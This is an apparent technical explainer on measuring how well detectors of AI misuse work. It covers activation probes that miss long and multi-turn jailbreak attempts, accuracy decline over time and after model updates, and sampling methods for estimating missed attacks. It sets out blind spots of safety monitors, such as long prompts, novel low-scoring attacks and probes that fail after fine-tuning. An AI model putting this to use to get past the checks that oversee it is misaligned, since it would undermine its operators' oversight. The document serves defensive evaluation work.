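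The maximum probe has the opposite problem. Each of its 20 heads scores every token in its own learned way and contributes its highest value. A longer text offers more chances of a high value, so harmless long prompts score high too. The sliding-window probe compromises by averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average. It worked on long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones.

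Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The long-trained probe missed about three long attacks and the sliding-window probe missed seven, too small a difference to show which probe is better. Multi-turn attacks remained hard for every probe in the table to detect, perhaps because the training data contained only 41 of them. Every detector also missed some attacks that were disguised to get past it.

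The ordinary attention probe was among the best designs on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, so a developer who relied on such tests might well have deployed it. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the roughly 8% of prompts for which the sliding-window probe's score was uncertain, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide.

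### Choosing seeds and designs on short prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the weighted test error, compared with the median seed, by 0.3 percentage points for the median design and 0.8 points on average. For one linear probe, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median one. The choice of design mattered more than ten times as much as the choice of seed did for the median design.

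The seed that did best on the test data was often not the one chosen on the validation data. Choosing it would have lowered the error by 2.1 points, averaged over ten designs, so validation achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Part of the remaining gain is selection bias, because the lowest of 100 noisy test errors is partly luck. But two seeds can also do equally well on short prompts and very differently on long ones, and the validation data could not show this difference. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data would bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

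To compare two designs, they used a bootstrap over seeds:

1. Take the validation and test losses of all 100 seeds of each design.
2. Draw 100 seeds of each design at random, with replacement.
3. For each design, pick the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss and note its test loss.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the first design has the lower test loss.

The sliding-window probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the best design from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model rewrites programs to improve their scores, 51% of the time, so the two are about equally good.

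This bootstrap accounts for chance variation from the seeds but not from the choice of test prompts, and some groups have few prompts. For example, the published false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations. The bootstrap also uses the same nine kinds of test data throughout, so 99.6% is not the probability that the sliding-window probe would do better on a tenth kind.

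The ranking also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With the original weights, the attention probe came joint third, although it missed 92% of long attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came eighth. With the later weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first. The overall figures are hard to check. The nine published error rates for the attention probe average 7.3% under the stated weights, but the published overall error is 3.53%, probably because the calculation groups the datasets differently. The separate rates are more useful to an operator, who can combine them in the proportions they expect in a particular deployment.

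### Reweighting the test examples

Combining rates in new proportions is a simple case of importance weighting. Suppose the deployment differs from the test only by covariate shift, so that the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct label. Write e(x) for the probability that the detector is wrong about input x, p_T(x) for how common x is in the test data and p_D(x) for how common it is in the deployment. The deployment error is then

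Σₓ p_D(x) e(x) = Σₓ p_T(x) w(x) e(x), with w(x) = p_D(x) / p_T(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so the developer can estimate it by multiplying each test example's error by its weight w and averaging the results. If an input is five times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, each test example of that input gets a weight of five.

Shimodaira proposed such weights in 2000 for fitting models. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied them to the held-out errors in cross-validation:

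weighted CV error = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ_{i in fold j} w(xᵢ) ℓ(f₋ⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where nⱼ is the number of examples in fold j and the other symbols are as before. They proved that with one example per fold, this is an unbiased estimate of the deployment error after training on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any kind of detector and any way of counting errors, because the weight cancels p_T(x) whatever it multiplies. It assumes that the weights are finite and known.

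In one simulation, *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* fits a straight line to a curve, using 150 examples that mostly lie to one side of the region where the line will be used. A setting controls how strongly the fit favours examples near that region. Choosing this setting by ordinary cross-validation gave an average squared error of 0.356 in the new region. Weighted cross-validation gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 from choosing with the true test errors. The paper also defends weighting against critics who argue that a flexible enough model makes it unnecessary. It argues that developers still have to choose how flexible the model should be, and that ordinary cross-validation is heavily biased for making that choice.

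The attention probe gives a simple illustration, with its miss rates rounded to 10% on short attacks and 88% on long ones. Suppose a test set has 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are short and 100 long. The measured miss rate is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 88% = 17.8%.

If half the attacks in the deployment are long, each short attack gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each long one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The probe missed 90 short attacks and 88 long ones, so the weighted miss rate is

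(90 × 0.56 + 88 × 5) / 1,000 = 49%.

The reweighted estimate is less precise, because half of it rests on 100 examples. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which here gives 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360. That implies a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The rule is a little pessimistic in this case. If the developer measures the two miss rates separately and then averages them, the standard error is 1.7 points. With only ten long attacks among the 1,000, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40.

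Developers can make the estimate more stable by shrinking the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. Sugiyama and colleagues describe doing this in training by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the illustration, a power of 0.5 makes the estimate more precise by raising the effective sample size from 360 to 800, but the estimated miss rate falls to 29.5%, far below the true 49%.

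Calculating the weights is easy when only prompt length matters and there are two lengths. But a probe reads thousands of activation values, and nobody can count how common each combination is. One workaround is to train a second classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability c of coming from the deployment, that input's weight is c/(1 − c). The better this classifier works, the more extreme the weights become. In Fomin's collection of malicious prompts, the activations usually revealed the source dataset, so reweighting an estimate from some of those datasets to another would often produce weights that are close to zero or enormous.

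Reweighting a miss rate also requires knowing the mix of attacks, because a miss rate is an average over attacks only. Operators can easily see that half of their traffic is long, but the share of attacks that are long may be different. They could work out the mix of attacks from the mix of traffic if prompts of each length were as often malicious in the deployment as in the test set. That is rarely true, because developers choose how many attacks to put in a test set. Without confirmed attacks to count, an operator can at least calculate a range. If a share s of attacks is long, the probe's miss rate is 10% + 78% × s, which is 26% when a fifth of attacks are long and 72% when four fifths are.

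### Correcting for a changed base rate

Label shift is easier to handle, because the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when only the base rate changes. If operators know the new base rate π, they can calculate precision from the earlier formula.

If they don't know it, they may be able to estimate it from the share of deployment traffic that the detector flags. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the flagged share is q = πd + (1 − π)f, and therefore

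π = (q − f) / (d − f).

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 5.7% of the traffic. The base rate is then (5.7 − 1)/(95 − 1), or 5%, and no one has to label any deployment data to calculate it.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) generalises this formula to any number of classes and proves that the estimate converges to the true rates as the data grow. Its running example is a classifier of chest X-rays that predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients in summer and 5% in January. The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as each class looks the same as before, every class in the new data also occurs in the old data, and the classifier's outputs distinguish the classes. For a detector with two classes, the last condition only requires that d and f differ. Under the same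 conditions, a change in the flagged share shows that the base rate has changed.

The base-rate estimate is nearly useless when dangerous transcripts are rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous, the same detector flags 1.0094% of traffic, only 0.0094 percentage points more than if none were dangerous. If the developer had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimated base rate would be 0.116%, almost 12 times the true rate. With a measured rate of 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. Even if the developer knew the false-alarm rate exactly, a sample of a million transcripts would give a standard error of about 0.011%, slightly more than the base rate.

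The rates d and f also have to come from held-out data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the formula on artificial data after training a neural network on equal numbers of two classes. The estimates averaged 18.1% when one class made up 10% of the new data, and 80.9% when it made up 90%. They had measured the network's error rates on its own training data, which probably explains most of the bias. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of new examples of either class flags 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%, of data with a true base rate of 10%. If it makes no errors on its training data, the formula uses d = 1 and f = 0 and returns 18%. With the true rates, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it would return 10%.

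Saerens and colleagues prefer a second method, which uses the scores themselves. It requires a detector whose score s is a good estimate of the probability that an example is dangerous, given the base rate in training. Bayes' theorem converts the score to a new base rate by changing the odds:

new odds = s/(1 − s) × [π_D/(1 − π_D)] / [π_T/(1 − π_T)],

where π_T is the base rate in training and π_D the one in deployment. A score of 0.99 from a detector that trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples means odds of 99 to 1. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. The conversion keeps the examples in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC, but it stops an operator from reading 0.99 as near certainty.

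When the new base rate is unknown, the method starts from the old one, converts all the scores, takes the average of the converted scores as a new estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the same experiment, it gave 14.7% for a true rate of 10% and 85.6% for a true rate of 90%. This is better than the first method, but it still overestimates the 10% rate by almost half, and Saerens and colleagues did not test it on anything as rare as sabotage or serious misuse.

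### Where the corrections fail

Importance weighting needs overlap. Every kind of input that occurs in the deployment must also occur in the test data:

p_T(x) > 0 wherever p_D(x) > 0.

Reweighting fails when the test set has no examples of a kind of input that occurs in deployment, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Kramár and colleagues' validation data contained no long prompts, so no choice of weights could have turned a miss rate of 10% into one of 88%. The software would assign weights to the short prompts that most resembled long ones and return an estimate based on them, possibly without reporting a problem. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore limit their method to regions where training examples are scarce but not absent.

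Lack of overlap is easy to notice when the difference is prompt length, but it can also involve something nobody recorded, which reweighting by length won't correct. Suppose the operator reweights by length and gets the estimate of 49%, but half of the short attacks in the deployment are multi-turn conversations, of which the attention probe misses about 36%. If the old test set had no such conversations, its 10% miss rate for short attacks is too low. The true rate for short attacks is 23%, and the overall miss rate is 55.5%.

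The base-rate correction can fail in the same way, which also misleads the operator about how common attacks are. Suppose 5% of prompts are attacks and the attention probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If attackers switch from short prompts to an equal mix of short and long ones, the detection rate falls from 90% to 51% and the probe flags 2.8% of traffic instead of 4.8%. An operator who still assumes a detection rate of 90% would estimate that attacks had fallen to 2.8% of prompts, although they still made up 5%.

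*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this problem by dividing each class into subclasses and letting the share of each subclass change. Short and long attacks would then be separate subclasses. This handles a new mixture of familiar attacks, but it still assumes that only the mixture changes, so it would fail on a new kind of attack.

Neither correction works when the meaning of "dangerous" changes. The sliding-window probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If Google forbade all such questions, the probe would miss 93% of them. The developer can fix the estimate by relabelling the old test set under the new rule, if that set contains enough of the newly forbidden questions. Relabelling is harder for deception, because the transcript alone may not be enough to tell whether the AI was deceptive.

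Unlabelled deployment data can't show which kind of shift has occurred. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift settle the probability of each label for each input. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 prompts, 100 mention malware and 50 of those are dangerous, while all the others are harmless. A simple detector flags every mention of malware. In the deployment, mentions rise from 10% to 20% of prompts. The detector's precision then depends on the assumed kind of shift:

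| Assumption | What stays the same | Share of prompts that are dangerous | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Half of the prompts that mention malware are dangerous | 10.0% | 50% |
| Label shift | All dangerous prompts and 5.3% of harmless ones mention malware | 15.6% | 78% |

Both rows fit the labelled test set and the unlabelled traffic perfectly, so collecting more of either kind of data would not help the operator choose between them. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a related example, in which no amount of such data reveals which of two features a classifier should rely on. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the problem to guarantees that must hold for each class separately, such as a guaranteed detection rate. Without labels from the new data, these guarantees also require an assumption about how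 labels depend on inputs.

Some methods predict accuracy from the classifier's confidence instead of from weights. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old test examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. They then estimate the error rate on new examples as the share that fall below the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method would probably not have exposed the attention probe's failure on long prompts, because the surrounding code pulls an attack's score towards that of harmless text. The probe may therefore be confident in its wrong verdict, and the method would count that verdict as correct.

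## How does accuracy change over time, and how is the decline measured?

A reweighted estimate describes a deployment at one moment, but a few months later the traffic will have changed, and perhaps the monitored model too. Developers who have timestamped examples can measure how fast a detector's accuracy declines by training it on older examples and testing it on newer ones.

### Why shuffled folds learn from the future

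Malicious programs come in families whose members share much of their code. As Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *TESSERACT*, k-fold cross-validation will probably put at least one member of every family in the training set, whereas a detector in use has to classify programs from families that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Jailbreaks form similar families because people copy templates that work. If a developer shuffles a year of prompts before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector may be tested on a template's first appearance in March after training on copies from April.

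Forward-in-time validation prevents this:

1. Sort the examples by date.
2. Train on the first six months, and choose all settings and the threshold from those months only.
3. Test on month seven.
4. Move everything forward by a month and repeat.

The second detector trains on months one to seven if the window expands, and on months two to seven if it slides. An expanding window keeps every dangerous example, which matters when there are few. A sliding window drops old examples that may no longer resemble current traffic, but old attacks can return. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that industrial partners still see malware years after it first appeared.

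The test should match the operator's real schedule. If labels take a month to arrive, the developer should leave a month's gap between training and test data. If the operator retrains only once a year, the test data has to extend twelve months past the training data.

### Strict time order in malware detection

Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints on a realistic test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
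- Within each test period, malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can succeed by recognising the date, for example from a newly released programming feature.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must match the share in real use.

They applied these to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives F1 scores for two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. F1 combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R).

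| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Most of the decline came from missed malware. In the time-ordered test, DREBIN's monthly detection rate averaged 48% and MaMaDroid's 20%, while precision stayed at about 75% for both. An operator who judged these classifiers by the share of their alerts that were correct would have noticed little of the decline.

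The third constraint matters because an unrealistic base rate can hide the decline. When 90% of the apps in both training and test were malicious, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 in the time-ordered test. Flagging every app would have given an F1 of 0.95, so the score had almost no room to fall.

To compare classifiers over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT):

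AUT(f, N) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1,

where f(xₖ) is the F1 or another measure in test month k and N is the number of months. It is essentially an average over time, with 1 as the best possible value. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features.

AUT is an average, so it doesn't show how scores changed over time. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, and so do the same scores in reverse order. DREBIN scored higher than the neural network in the first few months and lower later, so a developer who retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer DREBIN despite its lower AUT.

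Retraining DREBIN every month on all new apps, with correct labels, raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.82. This took about 72,000 labels, and the AUT was still below the 0.91 from cross-validation. Labelling only the 1% of apps the classifier was least certain about took 709 labels and achieved over half of the gain. The gains would probably be smaller in practice, because the experiment used settled antivirus verdicts as labels. Verdicts take about a year to settle, so an operator retraining every month would not have had them. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, adds that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

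### How much depends on the chosen dates

A classifier can score unusually well on a single split in time. Chow and colleagues trained several malware classifiers on one year and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. When they trained on 2017 and tested on 2018, the classifier MalScan had an AUT of 0.83 on one dataset, slightly better than DREBIN's 0.80. On the three earlier pairs, MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.53, and DREBIN between 0.63 and 0.75. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all such splits. MalScan's mean is 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and DREBIN's mean is 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

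The dates used to sort samples can also be unsuitable. Pendlebury and colleagues sorted apps by a date stored in each app's own file. Chow and colleagues object that attackers can easily change this date, and that it records when someone built the app rather than when the app reached the market and a detector had to classify it. They recommend using the publication date. For a detector of malicious prompts, the equivalent is the date a prompt arrived in the traffic, even if someone wrote its template a year earlier.

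Matching the dates doesn't remove other shortcuts. When Chow and colleagues took harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from other markets, their best classifier had an F1 of 0.94. Its F1 fell to 0.08 when they swapped the two sources in the test data.

### Detectors of misuse on later attacks

Few such measurements exist for AI systems, and most of them concern malicious requests. No published study seems to have followed a detector of deception or sabotage through months of real use.

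Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test, in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They fine-tuned a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using data from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023. Over the following nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of attacks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month.

Weekly retraining raised the detection rate to 99.7%, whether the labels came from people or from the previous week's detector (self-labelling). Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for the old detector to catch most of the new ones. But when the first detector was trained on only one week of labelled data, self-labelling gave a detection rate of 97.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained.

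The measured decline is partly simulated. The harmless prompts are real and dated, but 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates on a website, weighted by users' votes. Each template therefore appears about 39 times on average. A detector retrained weekly has already seen any template that appeared in an earlier week, so the 99.7% is mostly a detection rate for repeated templates. The retrained detector caught only 12% and 9% of two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the data.

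Piet and colleagues also tried checking whether a suspicious prompt gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This method doesn't depend on familiar wording. It caught 59% and 40% of the same attacks, but did worse than the retrained detector on the ordinary data.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports a vendor's own figures for a safety filter in production. On one new kind of content, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the filter scored 21.56 out of 100 before retraining and 98.98 two versions later. This gap is a poor guide to typical decline, because the vendor retrains in response to scenarios that the filter handles badly. The filter's scores on general safety benchmarks stayed about the same across all versions, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the failure.

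### When the monitored model changes

*LAMDA* (2025), a later malware benchmark, attributes drift to changes in developers' habits, updates to Android and, above all, adaptation by malware authors. Detectors of AI behaviour face similar changes as customers find new uses for a model and operators give it new tools. For an activation probe, an update to the model can also change the activations, even if the users and their requests stay the same.

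In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on the same held-out prompts. Some updates quantized the models, storing their weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others fine-tuned them with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of additional weights. QLoRA combines the two.

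| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 54% |

The decline also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% of probes for harmful requests and 8% of probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC understates the practical loss. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

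Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat every combination of layer and random seed as independent, when the 720 LoRA results come from only 24 combinations of model, target and fine-tuning run. The contrast with quantization is still large, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found it. That paper reports clear losses after fine-tuning on refusals, using the same set of prompts on which Duan's probes were most stable. Developers therefore can't assume that probes for a target will stay accurate after the next update because they did after the last one.

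When a probe fails after an update, the model's activations usually still contain the information it needs. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without using any labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed repair in a smaller experiment. These updates all kept the model's architecture, but a company that switches to a different model will normally have to train a new probe.

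### When people respond to the detector

Deploying a detector can itself change the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the everyday example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Perdomo and colleagues founded the theory of such effects in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys it. The theory makes the distribution of the data depend on the deployed detector θ:

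performative risk(θ) = average of ℓ(θ; z) over examples z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying θ. A test on old data instead averages over D(θ₀), where θ₀ is the detector in use when someone collected the data.

A detector's overall detection rate can fall even if users behave as before and it remains as good at catching each kind of misuse. Suppose 100 users attempt one kind of misuse, of which the detector catches 95%, and another 100 attempt a second kind, of which it catches 40%. Its overall detection rate is 67.5%. If the operator bans everyone the detector catches, 5 users of the first kind and 60 of the second remain. When they try again, the detector catches about 44% of them.

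Retraining changes the data again. A detector is performatively stable if it is already the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable detector if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the detector and the loss function is well behaved. A stable detector does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk, because a different detector might produce data that are easier to classify.

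Forward-in-time validation cannot measure this effect in advance, because even the later examples in an old dataset were produced while the old detector, or no detector, was in use. Piet and colleagues, for instance, assume that attackers don't know about the detector, so their measured decline doesn't include any response to it.

### What a 1% threshold guarantees

Operators often set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% and expect the rate to stay there. Conformal prediction, a family of methods with guarantees for finite samples, shows when this is justified. Take n harmless examples that played no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position

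k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the intended false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 examples and α = 1%, k is 991, so nine of the harmless examples score above the threshold.

If a new harmless example is exchangeable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. Ten of those ranks are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%. The method needs at least 99 harmless examples, because with fewer, k would exceed n.

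This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. If each set has 1,000 independent examples, about one set in twenty gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 1.6%. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so the detector could miss every attack without violating it.

Drift breaks exchangeability. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound on the damage, which also allows the developer to give recent examples more weight when setting the threshold. For false alarms, it becomes

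false-alarm rate ≤ α + Σᵢ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of example i, Z is the sequence of old examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. As *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) explains, d is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Under exchangeability, swapping changes nothing and every d is zero. For independent examples, each d is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

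Suppose harmless traffic shifts by a distance of 0.002 each month, and the operator calibrates on equal numbers of examples from the past twelve months. The examples are 6.5 months old on average, so the bound is 1% + 2 × 6.5 × 0.2%, or 3.6%. If the operator instead halves the weight of examples with each month of age, the average age falls to two months and the bound to 1.8%. This weighting makes the calibration less precise, because it reduces the effective sample size from twelve months of examples to three.

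The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may stay near 1%. An operator rarely knows how far the traffic has shifted and can't know how far it will shift next month, so the bound is mainly useful for choosing weights.

### Alarms on inputs and tests on errors

The easiest way to look for drift is to compare recent inputs or scores with older ones and raise a warning when they differ. This needs no labels, but it may raise a warning when accuracy hasn't changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, altered images of handwritten digits in several visibly obvious ways. Only one of these changes, moving the digit within the image, consistently and seriously harmed the classifier's accuracy. Similarly, if a chatbot's traffic suddenly included a new language, the comparison might trigger a warning every day even though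 the detector worked as well as before.

The same alarm may not go off when a detector starts missing more dangerous transcripts. When one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous, nearly all alerts are false alarms, which is also why the base-rate estimate failed. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the detection rate falls from 95% to 50%, the expected number of alerts in 100,000 transcripts falls only from about 1,009 to 1,005, while random variation is about 32. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would nearly double the number of alerts. Watching scores is therefore a reasonable way to check for false alarms but a very poor way to check for misses.

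A detector's confidence isn't a reliable warning of falling accuracy either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a model update by slightly disturbing the numerical representations that a safety classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. The real updates in Duan's study usually did much less damage, so this experiment shows that a detector can fail with little drop in confidence, but it is weaker evidence of how likely such failures are.

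Podkopaev and Ramdas test the error itself, which requires labels for at least some deployment examples. Their method warns when

L_t > U + ε,

where U is an upper confidence bound on the error in the original test, L_t is a lower confidence bound on the deployment error after t labelled examples, and ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. With a measured test error of 10%, a margin of 2.5 points for uncertainty and a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound has to pass 17.5%.

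For L_t, Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false warning stays below a chosen limit, however often the operator looks. An ordinary confidence bound would not work because it is valid for only one look at the data. With weekly tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false warning in a year would be 93%.

The test can be slow to detect a failure. When the data keep drifting, it tracks the average error since monitoring began, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), so a long period of low error can hide a later rise. If the error is 5% for the first 1,000 labelled examples and then jumps to 20%, the average passes 10% only after another 500 examples, even without any allowance for uncertainty. Starting a new test at every time step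 avoids this problem but makes some false warnings inevitable. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that smaller increases in error take longer to detect on average.

Dangerous transcripts are rare, so missing them barely changes the overall error rate, and the operator has to test the miss rate separately. That test can use only transcripts that someone has confirmed as dangerous. At ten a month, collecting even 50 takes five months.

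## How can accuracy be measured in the deployment itself?

Operators usually find dangerous transcripts by having people review the detector's alerts. These reviews label every alert, so the operator can calculate precision. They don't reveal the miss rate, because nobody reads the dangerous transcripts that raise no alert. An operator who counted only the cases found this way would calculate a detection rate of 100% for any detector.

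Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects whether doctors verify it, for example if only patients with a positive scan get a biopsy. The remedy is to verify a random sample of the negatives too.

### Labelling a sample of unflagged transcripts

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts, and reviewers find that 40 of the 1,000 are dangerous. They then read 2,000 transcripts drawn at random from the 999,000 unflagged ones and find one dangerous case. Each transcript in the sample stands for 499.5 unflagged ones, so the detector missed an estimated 500 dangerous transcripts. The estimated detection rate is

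40 / (40 + 499.5) = 7.4%.

A single case gives a very imprecise estimate. The exact 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 13 to 2,780, which corresponds to detection rates from 76% down to 1.4%.

If reviewers found no dangerous cases in the sample, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector missed fewer than about 1,500 dangerous transcripts, and so caught at least 2.6% of the total. To show that it caught at least half, they would have to read more than 70,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a dangerous one.

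Labelling errors also have a large effect. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless transcript in the sample as dangerous, the estimated number of misses rises by 500. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had several language models label conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. With very detailed written definitions, the frontier models disagreed on fewer than 3 conversations per 1,000. That rate is impressively low for content moderation, but even 1 per 1,000 would leave about 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts in dispute, twice the estimated number of misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every dangerous verdict in the sample, which takes little time because there are so few.

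Social media companies have an easier version of the problem. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes how Facebook labels a sample of the content its users see and publishes the share that breaks its rules, such as 2 posts in 1,000 for hate speech. Multiplying that share by the number of posts gives the total number of violations, and dividing the number of violations removed by this total gives the detection rate. A random sample of 10,000 posts contains an average of 20 violations when the share is 2 in 1,000, but only one when it is 1 in 10,000.

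The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and detection rate, because companies could otherwise report whichever measure suits them. A detector that flags nothing would classify 99.9% of posts correctly if one post in 1,000 breaks the rules.

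### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Many of a detector's misses probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers will find more of them by reading a larger share of the high-scoring transcripts. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weight each dangerous transcript they find by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ 1/rᵢ,

where the sum runs over the dangerous transcripts in the sample and rᵢ is the probability that transcript i entered the sample.

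Suppose the operator divides the 999,000 unflagged transcripts into the 9,000 with the highest scores and the other 990,000, and reviewers read 1,000 from each group. They find 50 dangerous transcripts in the high-scoring group and none in the other. Reviewers read one in nine of the high-scoring transcripts, so the estimate is 450 misses and a detection rate of 8.2%. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%, compared with the earlier interval of 1% to 76% from the same number of labels.

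Only the upper end of the detection rate estimate has improved. The 50 cases are strong evidence that the detector missed several hundred, which rules out a high detection rate. The lower end depends on the low-scoring group, which could still contain thousands of misses even though all 1,000 transcripts sampled from its 990,000 were harmless.

If the misses have low scores, this design does worse than a plain random sample. The table assumes 450 misses and 2,000 labels.

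| Sampling | Where the misses are | Standard error of the estimated number of misses | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | Anywhere | 474 | 41% |
| By score | All in the high-scoring group | about 60 | practically zero |
| By score | All in the low-scoring group | 667 | 63% |

In the last row, the operator has a 63% chance of estimating zero misses and a detection rate of 100%. The estimated number of misses is still unbiased, because each low-scoring case in the sample counts as 990, but this doesn't help much when the operator draws only one sample. New kinds of attack may well get similarly low scores. For instance, the attention probe for Gemini missed most attacks in very long prompts because the surrounding code pulled their scores down. If reviewers skipped the low-scoring group, rᵢ would be zero there and no weighting could recover the misses.

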